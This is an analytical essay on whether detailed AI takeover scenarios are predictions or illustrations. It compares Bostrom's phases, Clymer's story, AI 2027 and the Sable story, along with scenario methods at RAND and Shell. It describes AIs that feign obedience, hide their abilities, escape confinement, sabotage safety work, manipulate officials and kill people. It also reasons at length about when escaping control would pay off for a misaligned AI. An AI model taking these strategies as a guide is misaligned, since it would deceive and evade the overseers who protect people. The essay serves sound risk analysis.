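# Whether detailed AI takeover scenarios are predictions or illustrations

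## What a takeover scenario is and what can be claimed for it

An AI takeover scenario is a step-by-step account of how AI systems could gain control that humans cannot take back. Some take up a paragraph or two of a research paper. Others, such as *AI 2027* and the story of an AI named Sable in the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, are long narratives with invented companies. Most authors say they are not predicting the events they describe, yet readers, critics and policymakers often treat the scenarios as predictions. Whether that reading is fair depends on what the author claims about the path, which is the exact sequence of events, and about the outcome, which is the end state that many different paths may share.

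Researchers and governments more often speak of "loss of control". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the evidence on AI risks, uses the term for situations in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts the same definition and adds that even in irreversible cases, people might survive but have no say over their future. People can also lose control passively, by relying on AI for more and more decisions. Takeover scenarios describe active loss of control, in which an AI system itself works against human control. Most discussion of loss of control is about this active form, according to *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026).

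### The ideas behind the stories

A takeover story needs an AI with some reason to act against people. The usual reason is misalignment, meaning the AI pursues goals its developers did not intend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes two ways this can happen. Developers may reward an imperfect stand-in for what they want. In one experiment, training on people's ratings of answers taught AI systems to persuade the raters more often, although the answers were no more likely to be right. Or the AI may draw the wrong lesson from its training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place, and when they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place.

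The AI must also be able to win. Many scenarios therefore involve superintelligence, an AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task, and a takeoff, the period in which AI moves from roughly human ability to that level. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a position strong enough for complete world domination a "decisive strategic advantage". Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014) summarizes his argument that a fast takeoff makes this easier to reach, because a lead of a few months over the next developer then amounts to a larger gap in ability. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, objected in the same post that new technologies usually spread before a small group can use them to dominate. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world.

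Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argued that even an AI with a harmless goal could have reason to seek power, because things such as staying in operation, better technology and more resources help with almost any goal. For example, an AI with the goal of making 32 paperclips could use extra resources to keep checking that it had made 32, as long as it had no better use for them.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow disputes part of this. He modelled an agent with randomly selected desires and found that it was biased towards choices that leave less to chance and towards keeping its present desires. He did not find that it was more likely than not to seek resources. One reply is that resources matter because they put an agent in a better position for later choices, and that his models contain no actions that do this.

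Bostrom put two limits on the argument. Competition with other agents of similar power might change what an AI has reason to do. And even where the argument holds, he wrote, it lets us predict what an AI would seek but "not the specific actions" it would take. A scenario consists largely of specific actions, so the argument can support a claim about a scenario's outcome much more readily than a claim about the steps leading to it.

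### Five claims for one sentence

Suppose a scenario contains the sentence "An AI copies itself to rented servers and earns money there." Its author could be making any of five claims.

| Claim | The sentence, reworded to fit | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Point prediction: a particular path or date will occur | By the end of 2028, an AI will copy itself to rented servers and earn money there. | 2029 arrives and no AI has done it. |
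| Conditional forecast: something would probably follow if stated conditions held | If a misaligned AI can copy its own files and rent servers, it will probably do so and earn money there. | AIs in that position mostly do something else. |
| Lower bound: an AI could do at least as well as the plan described | An AI of a stated ability could get at least as much money and computing power as this plan would bring. | The plan would fail for an AI of that ability. |
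| Illustration: the events show how an abstract argument could play out | Renting servers and earning money is one way in which an AI might gather resources. | The events are impossible, or do not fit the argument. |
| Test of a policy: the events show how a rule or safeguard would perform | If an AI tried this, would identity checks on cloud customers stop it? | The checks make no difference to the story, or the author has misunderstood how they work. |

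The sentence as first written has no date, so nothing that happens could refute it. Adding a deadline helps, but an AI that had copied itself would have reason to hide, so a lack of reports by the deadline would be only weak evidence that it hadn't. An author who gave the event a 20% chance also isn't wrong just because it doesn't happen. Testing whether that author's probabilities are reliable would require comparing many such predictions with what happened.

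Conditional forecasts are common in this literature. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) summarises Cotra's 2022 argument that the most straightforward way of developing advanced AI is likely to lead to loss of control unless developers take specific countermeasures. If developers take them and nothing goes wrong, that does not refute her claim. The same caution applies to the invented sentence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February 2026, judged that the models of the time could not reliably pass the identity checks required to rent computing power. The absence of self-supporting AI copies up to that point is therefore weak evidence of what AIs would do once they could pass. The same report cites a laboratory study in which a model, given the opportunity, copied to new servers the code and weights (the numbers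 that make up a trained model) that researchers had presented to it as its own. The study shows that the first step can happen, but not how often it would, which is what "probably" is about. Authors can also put so much into the condition that very little is left to forecast, for example by assuming an AI that is able to escape, determined to escape and unwatched.

An author who offers a scenario as a lower bound claims only that the plan would work, and that the AI could use it or find a better one. The claim doesn't depend on which plan the AI would choose. If the servers cost $10,000 a month and the copies can earn only $6,000, the plan runs out of money and supports no bound. The AI might have a better plan, but the author would have to give some reason to think so. Whether the plan would work also depends heavily on how able the AI is. Failure at identity checks counts against the plan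 if the AI is a model from early 2026, but hardly at all if it is a superintelligence, so nobody can check the claim unless the author specifies the AI's ability.

Very little evidence can count against an illustration, though it can fail by illustrating the wrong thing. If the AI gets its money because an engineer happens to leave a bank password on a desk, the story is about careless engineers and doesn't explain why resources would be useful to almost any agent. Even a good illustration gives no reason to think its events are likely. If an author excuses a detail that proved wrong by saying the story was only an illustration, they cannot also use the story as evidence that a takeover is coming.

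A scenario can test a policy without being probable, and authors may choose scenarios for this purpose on grounds other than likelihood. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, did so openly in its 2025 scenario set *Advanced AI: Possible Futures*. Its researchers began with nine yes-or-no questions about the future, such as whether AI agents can speed up AI research at least threefold, which gave 512 possible combinations of answers. They discarded combinations that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to decisions, and grouped the rest into about ten narratives. They left out futures in which developers release powerful models openly and no large-scale misuse follows, because they thought misuse was more relevant to policymakers, not because they thought such futures unlikely. They also chose not to assign likelihoods. The number of scenarios that end badly therefore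 doesn't indicate how likely a bad ending is. Likelihood still matters for policy, because a government cannot afford to guard against every possible scenario.

### Scenario writing at RAND and Shell

Planners were writing scenarios long before anyone worried about AI takeover. Mitchell, in *Scenario Planning for the Twenty-first-Century Military Strategist*, traces the practice to the years after the Second World War and to Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation with close ties to the military. Kahn's *On Thermonuclear War* (1960) was, according to the Hudson Institute's *Herman Kahn*, the first book to analyse systematically the possible effects of nuclear war and the options open to strategists. (Kahn founded the institute.)

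He had almost no cases to work from, because no two nuclear powers had fought a nuclear war. In a text that the Hudson Institute publishes as *The Use of Scenarios*, he defined a scenario as an attempt to describe "a hypothetical sequence of events that could lead plausibly to the situation envisaged". Such sequences could serve as artificial case histories where real ones were scarce. He also thought that analysts would learn more from working through even a few arbitrarily chosen cases in detail than from abstractions. They stay with abstractions, he argued, because no single set of details seems especially worth the effort.

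Kahn's critics said that scenarios could be so far from reality as to mislead. He replied that "the scenario is not used as a predictive device", and that nobody could be certain a story had departed from a future that was still unknown. This is a good defence of scenarios as illustrations, but it doesn't support using them as predictions, because an author who doesn't know the future can't call a story likely any more than a critic can rule it out. Kahn did want scenarios to be plausible, which meant starting from a reasonable version of the present and having decision-makers behave as analysts would expect. But he warned against keeping only to the most probable events, since real history has often been implausible. In *Choosing a Perspective on the Future*, he described starting from an end state, desirable or not, and asking what sequence of events might lead there. A story made this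 way can show that a route to the ending exists, but it can't be evidence for the ending, because its author assumed it from the start.

The oil company Shell replaced forecasts with scenarios. Pierre Wack, an economist who directed the work there from 1971 to 1981, explained why in *Scenarios* (1985). He wrote that forecasts are dangerous because they are often reasonably accurate. Forecasters usually assume that tomorrow will be much like today, so their forecasts fail at major shifts, when a company needs them most. By 1971 Shell's planners had come to see forecasts as "a dangerous substitute for real thinking" in uncertain times.

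Their first scenarios combined the obvious uncertainties into four consistent futures, which top managers could not use. In September 1972 the planners returned with six scenarios in two families. In the A family, a disruption of the oil supply coincided with the renegotiation of a price agreement in 1975, and the three scenarios differed in the response: private enterprise, government intervention, or no solution. In the B family, there turned out to be enough oil. Wack's team did not find the B family convincing, but they wrote it because much of Shell was planning as though it were true, and they wanted managers to see what it would require. One B scenario, nicknamed "three miracles", needed large oil finds in every province at once, though Shell's own exploration staff gave each province only a 30% chance. It also needed producing countries willing to drain their reserves to meet consumers'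 demand, and no wars or accidents that would require spare capacity.

This is the main reason Shell wrote several scenarios. Wack warned that managers are likely to reject the exercise if they see only unfamiliar futures. If the set includes the future they expect, they can compare it with the alternatives. Having several scenarios also let Shell test plans. It asked its major operating companies to evaluate their strategies against two of the A scenarios, with one B scenario as a check. Even so, by Wack's estimate, no more than a third of the company's critical decision centres really acted on what they had learned.

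Harvard Business Review (2013) states that scenario planning at Shell "has never really been about predicting the future". But by Wack's account, his team regarded the disruption as predetermined by 1973. They did not know how soon it would come, how high prices would rise or how governments would react, "but we knew it would happen." He compared Shell to a canoeist who hears white water around the bend and has to get ready for it. So Shell's planners forecast an outcome but declined to forecast the path to it. They were right to decline, because the A family of scenarios had put the disruption in 1975 and it came in the autumn of 1973. Wack was writing twelve years later about his own success, so he may overstate how certain the team had been.

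*Defining scenario* (Spaniol and Rowland, 2018) reviewed how the planning literature uses the word and found that scenarios come in sets, as meaningful alternatives to one another. Takeover scenarios are often presented alone, so a reader cannot easily tell which events the author considers settled and which the author would readily change. The author's statement that the story is not a prediction does not help much either, since Shell's planners said the same while forecasting an oil crisis. Readers therefore have to judge from the evidence which of the five claims can be made for a scenario's path and which for its outcome.

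## How the best-known scenarios were constructed

How an author wrote a scenario is evidence of whether it is a prediction or an illustration. A reader can put more weight on an event the author worked out from a forecast than on one chosen because it was easy to explain, but in a finished story the two look the same. Four takeover scenarios are especially well known. Nick Bostrom's, from 2014, is an outline without dates or companies. The other three appeared in 2025 and are full narratives.

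### Bostrom's four phases

Chapter 6 of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) follows a single AI project. Bostrom assumes that no other AI is as capable as the project's and that nobody has taken effective safety measures in advance.

In the pre-criticality phase of Bostrom's scenario, programmers build a "seed AI", a system that can improve its own design, though at first they make most of the improvements themselves. The recursive self-improvement phase begins when the AI becomes better at designing AI than the programmers are. Each improvement then makes it better at finding the next one, so its ability rises rapidly. Bostrom argues that such an AI could then acquire other "superpowers", such as hacking, planning and manipulating people.

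In the covert preparation phase, the AI hides how capable it has become and acts obedient. If its makers keep it on an isolated computer, it persuades them to connect it to the internet or hacks its way out. It spreads to other machines and gets money, legally or illegally. To act in the physical world, it can take over automated laboratories, persuade people to help or pay for services. The overt implementation phase starts once secrecy no longer matters. The AI might kill everyone with a weapon it has prepared. Or it might ignore people and cover the Earth with solar panels, reactors and computing centres, perhaps within weeks, until nobody can live there.

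Bostrom arrived at these steps by asking what an AI with such superpowers could do, and he offers more than one option at almost every step. The outline therefore mostly holds if one detail fails. If hacking doesn't work, for example, the AI could still use persuasion. But all the later phases depend on the second. If skill at AI design did not lead to the other skills, or led to them slowly, people would have time to notice what was happening.

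In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom writes that a concrete scenario can at best set a lower bound on how quickly and efficiently a superintelligence could get what it wants. The most concrete example in his chapter on takeover, which involves nanotechnology, comes from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. Bostrom makes a stronger claim about the outcome, in the form of a conditional forecast. If the AI has no equals and people have taken no effective precautions, he thinks it would probably rearrange the Earth's resources to suit its goals.

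### Clymer's bad case

Joshua Clymer, a safety researcher at Redwood Research, wrote "How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 Years" (2025) as a deliberate bad case. In an interview for the Cognitive Revolution podcast episode *Blueprint for AI Armageddon*, he says that people don't really believe something could happen until they can picture it.

He started from the trend in the length of software tasks that AI agents could complete with a 50% success rate. By his account, they had gone within a year from tasks that take a person about two minutes to tasks that take about two hours. That is a doubling roughly every two months, though he noted that he had only a year of data. In the story, this growth continues and then speeds up.

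The scenario opens in February 2025 at a fictional company called OpenMind, whose model U2 can operate a computer. OpenMind trains the next model, U3, on thousands of programming and mathematics problems and reinforces the reasoning that leads to correct answers. U2 produces harder problems for this training. By October 2025, U3 writes almost all of the company's code but is poor at judging which experiments are worth running, so the engineers train it to forecast events, and then to predict the results of every machine-learning experiment on record. By winter, U3 chooses most of its own experiments and the staff skim about 1% of them. Each step saves time, and together they leave very little supervision, though nobody at OpenMind decides to stop supervising U3.

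U3, the AI in Clymer's story, later turns on people with a biological attack. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, cites the story in a podcast interview published in August 2026, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, as an example of how an AI might benefit from escaping its developer. As he remembers the plot, the AI offers protection from the disease only to countries that agree to help it. U3 makes this bargain because it still needs human labour. Any such plan faces the same problem, since an AI that kills most people too early loses the workers who keep its power stations and chip factories running.

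In his introduction to the story, Clymer says that it is not a prediction and that he doesn't expect progress to be so fast or AI so hard to control. He calls it his worst nightmare, taken from the most devastating of the futures he finds plausible. In the interview, he gave about a 30% chance that AI would be broadly competitive with humans within a year and about a 40% chance of AI takeover. He said the story was roughly how he imagined events would go if both happened.

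That last remark is a conditional forecast, and one of its conditions is that AI takes over. Readers can therefore learn something from the story about how a fast takeover would unfold, but not about whether one will happen. Herman Kahn's method of choosing an end state and looking for a way to reach it has the same limit.

### *AI 2027*: drafts, exercises and forecasts

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote *AI 2027* in the other direction, starting from the present. They asked what would happen next, wrote the period up to mid-2025, and continued period by period until they reached an ending. They threw out the draft and started again many times, and say they weren't trying to reach any particular ending. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, had worked on governance at OpenAI before founding the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI's future. Lifland wrote the first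 draft in early 2024, more than a year before publication, and the blogger Scott Alexander later rewrote several drafts to make them more engaging.

An ending reached this way is better evidence than one chosen at the start, because the authors could have reached a different one. How much better depends on whether writing the story could have changed their minds. When asked on AXRP how the team decided that the AI would be misaligned, Lifland said that this was probably just the team's median view going in, and that it is hard to change your view. He said they had tried to stay open-minded. Still, on this point the story mostly reflects what its authors already believed.

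They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which a group acts out how a crisis might unfold. According to the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page, an exercise lasts four hours and involves 8 to 14 people, and past participants include researchers at leading AI companies, congressional staff and journalists. Play starts at the scenario's April 2027, when an American company has just built an AI that codes better than any human and China has stolen it. Most exercises end with superintelligence, but in some the AI does what people intended and in others it is misaligned, and a few escalate into a world war. The exercises helped the authors see how governments and companies might react, but did not point to a single ending.

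The scenario comes with research supplements on computing power, timelines, takeoff, security and the goals AIs might have. The timelines supplement forecasts when AI could do all the coding involved in AI research. It uses a measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, of how long a task a model can complete with a 50% success rate. Task length is the time a skilled person takes to do the task. The forecasters extend the trend in this measure and estimate how long a task an AI would have to manage before it could replace human coders.

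A lot depends on how the length of tasks that AI can complete grows. In exponential growth, every doubling takes the same time. In the superexponential growth that Lifland describes, each doubling takes a fixed percentage less time than the one before. If the first takes six months and each later one takes 10% less, infinitely many doublings fit into 6 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 60 months, so within five years no task is too long. In the original model, Lifland gave a 45% probability to exponential growth, 45% to superexponential growth and 10% to something slower. He argues that an AI better than the best humans at everything would have no limit on task length, so growth must become superexponential at some point. He decided how sharply growth would accelerate largely by intuition about how much harder very long tasks are than long ones.

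The takeoff forecast covers the time after the superhuman coder arrives. For each later milestone, the authors estimated how long human researchers alone would need to reach it, and then how much AI would speed them up. A step that would take people five years takes six months if AI makes research ten times as fast. In the story, the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027 and superintelligence in December. The authors thought AI's progress through 2027 could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster.

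The team based only part of the story on the results of these models. They copied in the computing forecast because they had finished most of it early. They also listed possible goals for the AI and used the one that seemed most likely. But the timelines and takeoff forecasts came later, when moving an event by a year would have meant a lot of rewriting. According to Lifland, the takeoff forecast influenced the spacing of the milestones, but otherwise the two forecasts mainly explained the team's reasoning. An error in either forecast would weaken the case for the dates, but it wouldn't necessarily be the reason the team chose them.

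### The race ending

In the version from the AI Futures Project that ends in takeover, a fictional American company called OpenBrain uses each of its models to speed up work on the next. A Chinese rival, DeepCent, stays a few months behind. By September 2027, OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of Agent-4, each better at AI research than any human and about 50 times as fast. Agent-4 is misaligned, because its training mostly rewarded success at hard tasks and rewarded honesty only where somebody could check it. Researchers find signs that it is sabotaging safety work, but no proof. A committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using it. (A vote the other way leads to the scenario's slowdown ending.)

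Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, with the single goal of making the world safe for Agent-4. Agent-5 gains influence mainly by being useful. It gives officials better advice than anyone else can, does small favours, and breaks rules only when it is extremely sure nobody will find out. The authors chose not to give it the power to talk anyone into anything. They write that the story would make sense even if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist. By the end of 2027, people have probably lost their last chance to take back control, though almost nobody realises it.

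Agent-5 then uses its influence to gain physical power. It persuades the American military that China is building dangerous new weapons, and the Chinese AIs tell Beijing the same about America. Both countries set up special economic zones, where regulations don't apply and AI plans production. Agent-5 directs human workers through phones and augmented-reality glasses as they build the first factories. Some of the new capacity goes to consumer goods and weapons, but most goes to building more capacity. By the end of 2028, the zones produce a million robots a month.

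AI 2027 estimates that a fully robotic economy, cut off from the human one, would double in about a year, compared with about twenty years for the world economy today, and faster if the two could trade. Its main reason for thinking this possible is that a car factory can produce its own weight in cars in under a year, so a robotic economy might copy itself about as fast. The comparison is loose, because a car factory buys its steel, chips and electricity, whereas a self-copying economy would have to make them too. AI 2027 also points to plants and insects, which can double in weeks. It describes its story as speeding up economic growth by about 1.5 orders of magnitude, or roughly thirtyfold, which would cut a doubling time of twenty years to about eight months. It acknowledges that all of this is hard to predict.

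In 2029, the two governments agree to replace their AIs with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1. Both old AIs are misaligned, so the deal is really a compromise between them. In mid-2030, when Consensus-1 no longer needs people, it kills almost everyone with biological weapons. By 2035, its machines have spread through the solar system.

### Why Agent-4 does not escape

In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's safety team finds early in 2027 that an AI model, Agent-2, might be able to escape and survive on its own. The later Agent-4 is much more capable but doesn't try, which the scenario explains with the question "why would it?" No AI in the scenario copies itself to rented servers and earns money there.

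Lifland explained the reasoning at length on AXRP. Leading companies control most of the chips that run advanced AI. An escaped AI would have only the computing power it could take unnoticed, while the AIs inside the companies would keep improving with far more and eventually overtake it. Spreading to more machines would help, but it would also make discovery more likely, and discovery could unite people against it. An AI that stays can work on its own successor. If it seems trustworthy, the company lets it make more and more decisions, and the government does the same because officials who use it outperform those who don't. Eventually it can direct people who would have fought it if it had escaped.

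This reasoning fails in some situations. An AI that couldn't pass its goals on to its successor would soon be obsolete, and Lifland thinks this may be the strongest case for escaping. An AI already strong enough to defeat people might not need the company's chips, and one that found a government willing to host it could get chips elsewhere. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, added that staying is less useful if several companies are about equally advanced, since each AI would then influence only part of the government. Lifland replied that rivals would make escape less attractive too, because people could use their AIs to search for an escaped one.

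This choice is among the best argued in the scenario, and companies can use it. If the argument is right, the fact that an AI never tries to escape is very little evidence about its goals, and a company that guards only against escape is watching for the wrong thing.

### What the authors of *AI 2027* claim for it

The AI Futures Project calls the scenario its best guess and writes that "our goal is predictive accuracy." This is a much bolder claim than Bostrom's or Clymer's. The authors qualify it in several ways, some in the published text and some only in later interviews and posts.

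*AI 2027* has superhuman AI arriving in 2027, which its writers considered the single most likely year (their mode). Their medians, the years with equal probability on either side, were somewhat later, because AI might take decades longer than expected but could not arrive much before 2027. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander wrote that Daniel Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2027 to 2028 while they were working on the scenario. They kept 2027 because it was still his most likely year and because changing it would have been "annoying". Alexander suggested reading the story as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario, meaning there is about a one-in-five chance that things go at least that fast. In November 2025, seven months after publication, the project added a note to the scenario's page to prevent misunderstandings about the dates.

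AI 2027 also becomes more speculative as the story goes on. Its account of 2025 and 2026 largely extends existing trends. It describes April 2027 as the last point that feels anywhere close to a robust prediction. It compares forecasting October 2027, which is still before the takeover, to predicting the moves of a much better chess player.

Lifland told AXRP that on the big questions, such as how involved governments become and whether the AI is misaligned, the team wrote what it thought most likely. It then had to fill in many specifics, knowing that each was unlikely. For example, the AI, Agent-4, comes to value growth, knowledge and influence for their own sake. Lifland recalled giving that outcome a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%. It was still the team's leading guess, because no single guess about an AI's exact goal could be likely.

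Choosing the most likely event at every point would have made the scenario unusually uneventful. Lifland imagined an extraordinary event with a 3% chance of happening in any given month. A writer who always picks the likelier option will leave it out every time, yet the chance of at least one such event over three years is about two in three. The authors tried to allow for this, and Lifland thinks they should probably have included more surprises. But he also saw that critics can then point to a strange event and correctly say that it will almost certainly not happen.

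The authors were less sure of human extinction, the scenario's most famous event, than the story suggests. Lifland thought a misaligned AI that had taken over was less than 50% likely to kill everyone, and he said that many of the authors were close to 50% when they wrote the scenario. Such an AI would need very few resources to keep people alive. Lifland was much more confident that people would have lost control by then.

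### The Sable story

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares put their scenario in the middle of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025), after several chapters of argument. A company called Galvanic trains an AI, Sable, using untried methods. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a comparison with its own video version, quotes the passages that describe Sable's abilities. Sable has a long-term memory, reasons in strings of numbers instead of words, and gets better the more machines it runs on. Galvanic runs it on 200,000 chips for 16 hours, and each chip produces a hundred of these strings per second, for a total of over a trillion. If each string were worth one word, a person thinking 200 words a minute for 16 hours a day would need about 14,000 years to get through them.

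Galvanic has safeguards against escape that worked on its earlier models. But Sable develops new ways of thinking during the run, and an alarm that should have gone off doesn't. Sable knows that Galvanic will adjust it the next day based on its answers to a set of mathematics problems, so it thinks in a way that will strengthen the tendencies it wants to keep. It could prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem, but chooses not to because that would attract attention. Copies of Sable escape, then break back into the company and tamper with the smaller version that Galvanic is about to release. After a global pandemic, people increasingly rely on AI and robots to do the work of those who have died. Sable eventually remakes the Earth for its own purposes.

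*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* uses its setup "because it's plausible and easy to write," according to the page *Why did you pick this setup?* on the book's website. The authors set the story close to the present because a later setting would have needed many more invented details, not because they were sure that AI like Sable was coming soon. They expect the real future to be full of odd events that would look absurd in a story, so they consider theirs more plausible than reality and therefore less realistic.

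*One Extinction Scenario*, on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, states that its story "isn't a prediction" and that the chance of any particular path soon becomes very low. It expresses much more confidence in the ending, on the grounds that almost every path leads there. The same site calls the story an illustration that ties together the arguments in the first part of the book, and says that the case rests on those arguments.

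If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies makes Sable's expansion slower and easier to follow than other expansions its authors find plausible. It describes the ending, however, as their "actual best guess according to what's physically possible", so readers can't dismiss it as decoration, as they are allowed to do with the middle. The laws of physics only limit what Sable could do, though, and whether an AI would want to do it depends on the book's earlier arguments about goals.

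AI in Context changed much of Sable's design for its 40-minute video. Its version has no special memory, reasons in ordinary text and runs as many separate copies. The makers wanted a simpler story and an AI closer to existing ones, and they argue that a dangerous scenario needs no major breakthrough in design. If they are right, much of Yudkowsky and Soares's set-up could be removed without changing the ending. However, the simplified story's coherence doesn't prove that the plan would work for a simpler AI.

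### Where the four differ

| Scenario | AIs that matter | Does an AI escape? | Source of physical power | Duration | Status its authors claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | One | Yes, if its makers have confined it | Automated laboratories and human helpers, then its own factories | Undated; the final construction may take days or weeks | Lower bound for the path, conditional forecast for the outcome |
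| Clymer | One | Yes, as Lifland describes it | Survivors who agree to help | Two years | Not a prediction, but roughly the route he expects if AI advances quickly and takes over |
| *AI 2027*, race ending | Two, which agree on a joint successor | No | Factories built by people, then by robots | Mid-2025 to mid-2030 | Best guess, with less confidence from 2027 on |
| Sable | One | Yes | People, then robots | Starts near the present; deliberately slow expansion | Illustration of the path; the authors are confident of the outcome |

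All four stories end with AI in control, but they differ on how it gets there. They differ most on escape, which *AI 2027* says would usually be a mistake for the AI. If Yudkowsky and Soares came to agree, they would have to change the middle of the Sable story but could keep its ending.

The authors also made choices that change how hard takeover is for the AI. Yudkowsky and Soares chose a slower expansion than they might have, and Agent-5 wins without the extraordinary persuasive powers its authors think it might have. These choices make the AI's task harder, so a reader who finds the story convincing should find a stronger AI at least as threatening. Clymer's AI improves faster than he expected, which leaves people less time to respond, so a reader who finds his story convincing may still think the danger would be smaller at a slower pace.

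Some choices rest on arguments that a reader can check. Agent-4 stays where it is because of who owns the chips. Consensus-1 waits to kill people until its factories can run without them. Sable has strange preferences because its authors argue that training produces preferences nobody intended. Other choices have more to do with writing. *AI 2027* has one company well ahead of its American rivals because that seemed true in early 2024. By publication, the team could see the race getting closer, but Lifland told AXRP that changing this would have affected the whole story. He was also unconcerned about how long Consensus-1 waits and said the team had not thought much about the exact timing. The safety techniques that OpenBrain tries are meant to show that such a sequence is plausible, and the authors have no confidence that companies would try those particular ones.

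Many choices were made for both storytelling and realism. Yudkowsky and Soares made Galvanic fairly careful so that Sable would face a challenge, but not careful enough, partly because they think that is realistic. They also cite realism as part of their reason for having only one AI as capable as Sable.

A choice made for convenience can also support one made by argument. Agent-4's decision to stay pays off because OpenBrain has influence with the government, which is easier to believe if OpenBrain has no close American rival. Giving it closer rivals would therefore make that outcome less plausible. The AI Futures Project's later *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) puts two American competitors only a month behind OpenBrain.

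### A planned set of scenarios

Yudkowsky and Soares write that ten stories, or a hundred, might be more convincing than one. That would depend largely on how the stories differed. If all hundred assumed an AI that is hard to align and far more capable than people, they would show many paths from those assumptions without testing the assumptions themselves.

*The future of AI*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, presents five scenarios called Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off, each with two endings. The scenarios differ mainly in whether AI speeds up its own development or progress levels off, and in whether one developer dominates or several compete. Each has a section on its assumptions, so readers can reject an assumption before getting caught up in the story.

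In Plateau, AI progress slows because developers run out of good training data. In 2027 the leading company, FrontierAI, bets on a training run five times the size of any behind a public model. In the ending called "A bright winter", the new model is only slightly better. AI stocks crash, but people keep finding good uses for the technology. In "Decentralised mayhem", the training run succeeds. A competitor soon matches the result and releases its model for anyone to download, a research group removes the safeguards, and criminals use the uncensored versions in a wave of cyberattacks. The two endings share everything up to the result of the training run, so the reader can see how much depends on it.

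*AI 2027* also has two endings that share a starting point, but their aim was different. The race ending came first and describes what seemed most plausible to the writers. The second describes what they judged the most likely way for people to stay in control. The Centre for Future Generations wanted its set of scenarios to cover a range of possibilities. According to its account of the method, it began with 25 factors and cut them to the nine behind its yes-or-no questions, leaving out those that were mainly causes or effects of the others. For example, it left out a decisive strategic advantage because the researchers considered it a likely result of superintelligence.

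Twenty experts from outside the AI industry, including Kokotajlo and Lifland, then commented on the drafts. The researchers had first assumed that an arms race between governments would lead to open conflict, but some of the experts suggested a long standoff in which each side acted cautiously. Because the Centre was writing several scenarios rather than a single story, it was able to keep both outcomes as separate endings.

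The researchers covered more possibilities, so they had less room for each, and they merged scenarios that differed only in smaller ways. Plateau covers about four years, with both endings, in fewer words than *AI 2027* uses for 2027 alone. A reader who doubts that an AI could get from a company's servers to control of the world's factories will find far more to argue with in *AI 2027*, which describes who builds the first factory and why others allow it.

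## Scenarios as lower bounds on what an AI could do

Readers who doubt a takeover scenario usually object to one of its steps, saying for example that the first factory would take too long to build or that somebody would notice. An author who offers the scenario as a lower bound can answer that the AI would then use a better plan. The strength of that answer depends on three premises.

### The argument and its premises

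Suppose a person writes down a plan, W, by which an AI could take control. Suppose too that the AI can find W and can tell which of its possible plans is most likely to succeed. It would then pass over W only for a plan at least as good, so:

P(success | best plan) ≥ P(success | W)

The bar means "given". If W would succeed 30% of the time, the AI's best plan would succeed at least 30% of the time, because the largest number in a list is at least as large as any other number in it. The premises are harder to establish than this inference.

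The first premise is that W is feasible. If W has no chance of working, the inequality still holds, but the lower bound is zero, which is uninformative. A reader who is unsure whether W is feasible has to lower the bound. For example, someone who thinks W has a 20% chance of being physically possible, and a 50% chance of succeeding if it is, gets a bound of 10%.

The second is that W is available to the AI. A superintelligence would presumably think of any plan a human author had thought of, but it would also need the money, access and time to carry it out. People can also make a plan unavailable. If a company reads a scenario and fixes the security hole that the scenario's AI exploits, that plan no longer supports a lower bound on what AIs at that company could do.

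The third is that the AI can compare plans. Suppose W would succeed 60% of the time, but the AI chooses a plan that it rates at 80% and that would really succeed 20% of the time. It then does worse than if it had chosen W. If its estimates are never wrong by more than some amount e, then at worst it underrates W by e and overrates the other plan by e, so the plan it chooses has a chance of at least P(success | W) − 2e. With errors of up to 10 percentage points, a 60% chance for W guarantees only a 40% chance for the chosen plan. A superintelligence should judge most things well, but its estimates may be less reliable here because nobody has ever tried plans of this kind.

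Even with all three premises, the argument bounds only what an AI could do if it tried. For a single AI, the chance of a takeover is roughly:

P(takeover) = P(the AI tries) × P(success | it tries)

If an AI has only a 1% chance of attempting a takeover but would succeed 90% of the time, the chance of a takeover is 0.9%. A lower-bound scenario is evidence only about whether an attempt would succeed. Evidence about whether an AI would try has to come from other sources, such as arguments about misalignment and about why power is useful for almost any goal.

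Eliezer Yudkowsky, who did more than anyone to popularise the lower-bound argument, also distinguished what an AI could do from what it will do. In his chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), he used the name "Giant Cheesecake Fallacy" for concluding that an AI will do something because it can. He was criticising people who thought a safe AI was impossible because it could always rewrite its own goals. He replied that he wouldn't knowingly take a pill that made him enjoy murder, because he currently prefers that people don't die. The same objection applies to concluding that an AI will take over because it can.

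### Yudkowsky's nanotechnology example

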